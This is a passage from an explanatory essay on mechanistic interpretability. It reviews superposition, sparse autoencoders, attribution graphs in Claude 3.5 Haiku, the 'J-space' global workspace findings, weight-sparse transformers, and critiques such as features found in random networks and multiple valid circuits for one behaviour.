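The transformations worked on new sentences, so they probably did not just memorise their training examples, but they may have learned something simpler than grammar and meaning. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share words. Their examples of matching grammar do too. "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting" both contain "through", "their" and "when". A subspace that recorded only these small words could find many of the matches. Saha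 and colleagues found little overlap when they compared tokens at the same positions, but this comparison would miss a shared word that had moved one place.

They ran their controls with random transformations and shuffled labels on recurrent and image networks, not on language models. Repeating the language test with shuffled labels would show whether the training method can produce high scores without a real pattern. An untrained language model would also be a useful null model, because it may preserve enough information about a sentence's words to pass the retrieval test without having learned any grammar.

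Researchers could directly test whether grammar and meaning are separable functions by removing one subspace while the language model runs. If they are separable, removing the grammar subspace should produce ungrammatical sentences that still make sense, and removing the meaning subspace should produce grammatical sentences that don't. Saha and colleagues propose behavioural tests as the natural next step.

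## Tracing mechanisms below the level of layers

The strongest of the five claims about structure is that the interactions between a model's parts explain its behaviour. Damaging parts of the model isn't enough to establish this, as the microprocessor study showed. To test the claim by changing the information that passes between parts, researchers need parts that each do one recognisable thing. Layers and single neurons rarely do.

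### More features than dimensions

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes the mixed roles of neurons partly to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions.

Suppose a stream with two dimensions has to record three features. The model can give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, it multiplies the stream by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds up the products and treats a negative total as zero.

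| Features present | Stream | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one feature at a time, less well for two and not at all for three, so it suits features that rarely occur together, such as most topics and names. A stream with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions nearly at right angles to one another, which interfere much less.

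Superposition is a problem for ablation. Zeroing the first dimension in this example would erase feature 1 and weaken the other two, and we could not tell from the result that there were three features.

### Recovering the features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites the stream h as a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the stream from that list:

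f = ReLU(W_in h + b)

rebuilt h = W_out f

loss = |h − rebuilt h|² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts W_in, W_out and b to lower the loss, so the network learns to rebuild the stream accurately while activating as few features as possible, as weakly as possible. After training, each column of W_out is the direction of one feature. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

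The penalty also affects which features appear. In the example above, the autoencoder can rebuild (0.5, 0.87) from features 1 and 2, each with a strength of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A new feature pointing in that direction could rebuild it alone, with a strength of 1 and a penalty of λ. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, training will favour the combined feature. The features an autoencoder learns therefore depend partly on its settings and may not be the ones the model uses.

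A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. To trace those links, Lindsey and colleagues used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates them but uses features instead of neurons. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, had 30 million features. The researchers could then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, in which each node is an active feature and each link is an estimate of how much one feature contributes to another. They removed weak nodes and links and grouped related features by hand.

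The substitute model doesn't match the original exactly, so the graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for the difference between them. The substitute model also copies the original's attention weights, so the graph can't show why a head attended to one word and not another.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state and then the capital. The attribution graph contained these steps:

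1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that make the model likely to name a capital.
3. Both groups activate features that favour the word "Austin".

The graph also contained a shortcut to the answer, so the model seems to use two routes at once. The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time in the original model and measuring the others.

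| Group inhibited | "Texas" features | "Name a capital" features | "Austin" features |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Weaker | Largely unchanged | Weaker |
| "Capital" | Largely unchanged | Weaker | Weaker |

This is a double dissociation within a single sentence. The answers also changed in sensible ways. Inhibiting "Dallas" led the model to name other state capitals, while inhibiting "name a capital" led it to give words that weren't capitals.

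The most convincing test swapped one piece of information for another. In the sentence about Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a matching sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph predicted this answer, which a layer-importance score could not have done.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the measured effects is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a stronger change than removing them. Their technique also held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer had to match the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's final answer as the most important evidence. They also named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which made it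 harder to adjust their explanation to suit the results.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The Dallas example shows that a large model can contain a traceable chain of steps, but it is poor evidence of how much of the model's computation takes that form, because the researchers published the cases in which the method succeeded.

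### Information that many computations share

Lindsey also worked with Gurnee and colleagues (2026) to look for structure common to many prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes their search for a counterpart of the brain's global workspace. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes work separately, and a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the unnoticed control of breathing with a deliberate plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe and reason about.

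The researchers started with information that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the stream at layer ℓ affects the final stream at the same token and later ones:

J_ℓ = average of (change in the final stream / change in the stream at layer ℓ)

The average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the read-out matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the part of the stream they can build from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

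The researchers chose these directions for their effect on what the model says, then tested whether the model also reasons with them. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider". The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream. For instance, if those directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a stream of (3, 1, 5) would become (1, 3, 5). After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

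Over 50 such prompts, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study. Swapping the intermediate idea worked only if done earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model used the idea to find the answer, and that the swap didn't work just because the "ant" direction contained some "6".

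Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the stream. For each unspoken idea, such as China, the researchers averaged the streams from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the ideas. They split the result into a J-space part, which held about 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer came first |
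|---|---|
| The Jacobian-lens directions | 60% |
| The J-space part of the average | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

Most of the variation in the stream therefore has little direct effect on these answers.

### Reasoning, habit and depth

If many computations read the J-space, one swap there should change the answers to many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" did change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question like these, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Some computations therefore do share the J-space, but the sharing is far from complete unless many of the failures come from the lens, which can only find ideas named by a single token.

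Other tasks bypassed the J-space. When Sonnet continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how many characters a line had. They then changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties. In one example, the model's answer went from 46 to 65, but the same change did not move its line breaks. The pattern held across 11 passages.

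A similar test with Spanish text is weaker. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the wrong language but kept writing in Spanish. However, they made the swap only in the question, so the model could still have picked up the language from the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, over a range of layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while MMLU, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a text were essentially unaffected. Summaries, translations and sonnets got much worse. Crude pruning also preserves performance on multiple-choice tests while badly damaging writing, so part of this contrast may be unrelated to reasoning. The result on mathematics problems is harder to explain this way. Performance fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it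 answered at once, even though damage usually affects long answers more. This fits the idea that written steps can hold intermediate results in place of the J-space.

The lens gave meaningful readings only from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5, it showed 21, then 42, then 49 at increasing depths. The noise in the first third could be a fault of the lens, which is least accurate far from the output. To check, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names and measured the stream without the lens. In early layers, the stream changed gradually with the blend. From about 38%, it switched abruptly between the two countries. This is good evidence that processing changes at that depth, although the researchers sampled only 25 layers and the boundary may look sharper than it is.

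Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe an experiment that separates layers by what they do. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers barely affected naming but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. Removing it from the late ones made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Naming and avoiding thus depend on different layers. The late-layer result is unremarkable, however, because those layers are preparing the next word, so removing "France" there can only help the model avoid saying it.

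### How far the comparison with brains goes

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the study a landmark. They are impressed that the J-space arose in training without anyone designing it. Like the brain's workspace, it holds little at once. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

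They also list several differences between the brain's workspace and the J-space. They expect the brain's workspace to have its own type of neuron, with long connections, but the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Signals in the brain circulate and can sustain a thought, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, but the experiment with blended countries is only partial evidence that this happens in Claude.

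Another gap matters more for the question of organised parts. The theory describes a workspace that connects separate specialised processors, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space. They found that the next MLP amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and that a small set of attention heads carried the J-space directions between tokens. The J-space therefore resembles the common subsystem that Simon allowed for, but these findings don't show that the parts it connects are separate. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on whether the model has experiences.

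Anthropic studied its own models, so outside checks matter. In the collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on a model with public weights. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

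### Circuits that training makes simple

Researchers can also train a model to have simple circuits from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed as many units as they could without ruining the model's performance.

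One task was to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the text, which makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark. The circuit could do the task on its own, and deleting its few connections made the model fail.

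The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Clune and colleagues' evolved networks also became more modular when connections were penalised, and ordinary language-model training has no such penalty. Clear circuits of neurons therefore seem to form largely when developers train for them. Ordinary models could still have simple circuits made of directions, because the comparison counted individual neurons and coordinates, and superposition makes circuits look more complicated when they are counted that way. The sparse models were also tiny and took much more compute to train than ordinary models of the same ability, so their circuits are weak evidence about what a commercial model contains.

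### Features in random networks

Heap and colleagues (2025) challenged the value of features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature from example texts, and an automatic test measured how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. The scores were similar for trained and random models.

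A network with random weights still preserves information about its input text. If every occurrence of "violin" produces a similar residual stream, an autoencoder can find a "violin" feature that is easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about violins. An easily described feature is therefore not evidence of learned structure without a null model for comparison.

Defenders of the method can point to interventions. A random network doesn't complete the sentence about Dallas with "Austin", so a swap has no correct answer to change. This reply applies to the traced examples, but not to the many features that researchers have only labelled.

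### Several circuits for one behaviour

An intervention may still fail to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search systematically for every circuit that met the usual standards. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Different algorithms also matched the same network under causal tests.

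For example, a network can compute exclusive-or as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same outputs for all four inputs, so only the intermediate steps can distinguish them. But a network with spare neurons may contain signals that match both methods.

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. If a graph correctly predicts that activating "California" will produce "Sacramento", it isn't false just because a rival account makes the same predictions. Two routes may also both be real, as in the sentence about Dallas, and biologists are used to degenerate systems, in which different structures can do the same job. But researchers who accept this reply can claim only to have found a working description of the model, not its unique set of parts.

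### Good answers from tangled insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) raises a different doubt by comparing small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Others were trained by gradient descent to copy the finished picture.

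The bred and trained networks produced practically the same pictures but worked differently inside. In a bred network, changing one weight could open the skull's mouth or close an eye while the rest of the face stayed intact. Similar changes to the trained networks mostly distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks "fractured" because they compute one idea, such as left-right symmetry, separately in several places, and "entangled" because they mix ideas that should be independent. The researchers suspect that large models have the same fault.

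A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from a reusable idea of symmetry, but a language model has to use the same fact in many sentences. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with countries directly tests whether a model reuses one idea of a country. If it kept separate copies of "France" for questions about capitals and languages, one swap would not change both answers. One swap often did change both, so at least some ideas are unified. But the swap failed in 91 of 192 trials even at double strength, so a good deal could still be fractured.

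### Regular layers, irregular cases

Order that appears in averages can also be missing from individual cases. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models' mistakes on realistic tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions. For each mistake, they found the token where the answer went wrong and an alternative token that would have led to a correct answer. They then traced the difference between the two tokens' scores back through the layers.

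Looking at the input words alone explained nothing about 23 mistakes made by Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer model, so the researchers analysed full attribution graphs. The mistakes did not fall into a few clean types. Sorting them by how the preference for the wrong token built up with depth gave groups of 13, 7 and 3, but sorting them by where the preference came from gave unrelated groups. Agreement between the two groupings was −0.004, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

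However, the same graphs looked regular when averaged over thirds of the model. The table shows how much of the preference at the last token the graph traces to other words in the text, and how much it doesn't trace to any other token. It excludes the marker at the start of the text.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other words | About 0.27 | 0.51 | About 0.49 |
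| Remainder | 0.73 | About 0.49 | About 0.51 |

Tan and colleagues describe three phases, with context use peaking in the middle phase. The figures support a difference between the early layers and the rest, but the middle and late layers differ by only about 0.02. The influence of the start marker did grow with depth, from about 0.15 to between 0.27 and 0.36 on a related scale.

They also report that the largest changes nearly always came in the last few layers, and conclude that the model makes its final decision there. But they measured changes in absolute terms, and the total they were dividing up grew from 0.66 at the embedding to 18.85 at the last layer. The largest changes would therefore tend to come late even if each layer altered the preference by the same percentage.

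The two patterns are compatible, because a model's layers can follow a common sequence of stages while the features involved differ from one sentence to the next. A regular layer profile would then show the sequence but none of the specific paths through the features. A detailed graph of one sentence would show one such path, but not how often the model uses it.
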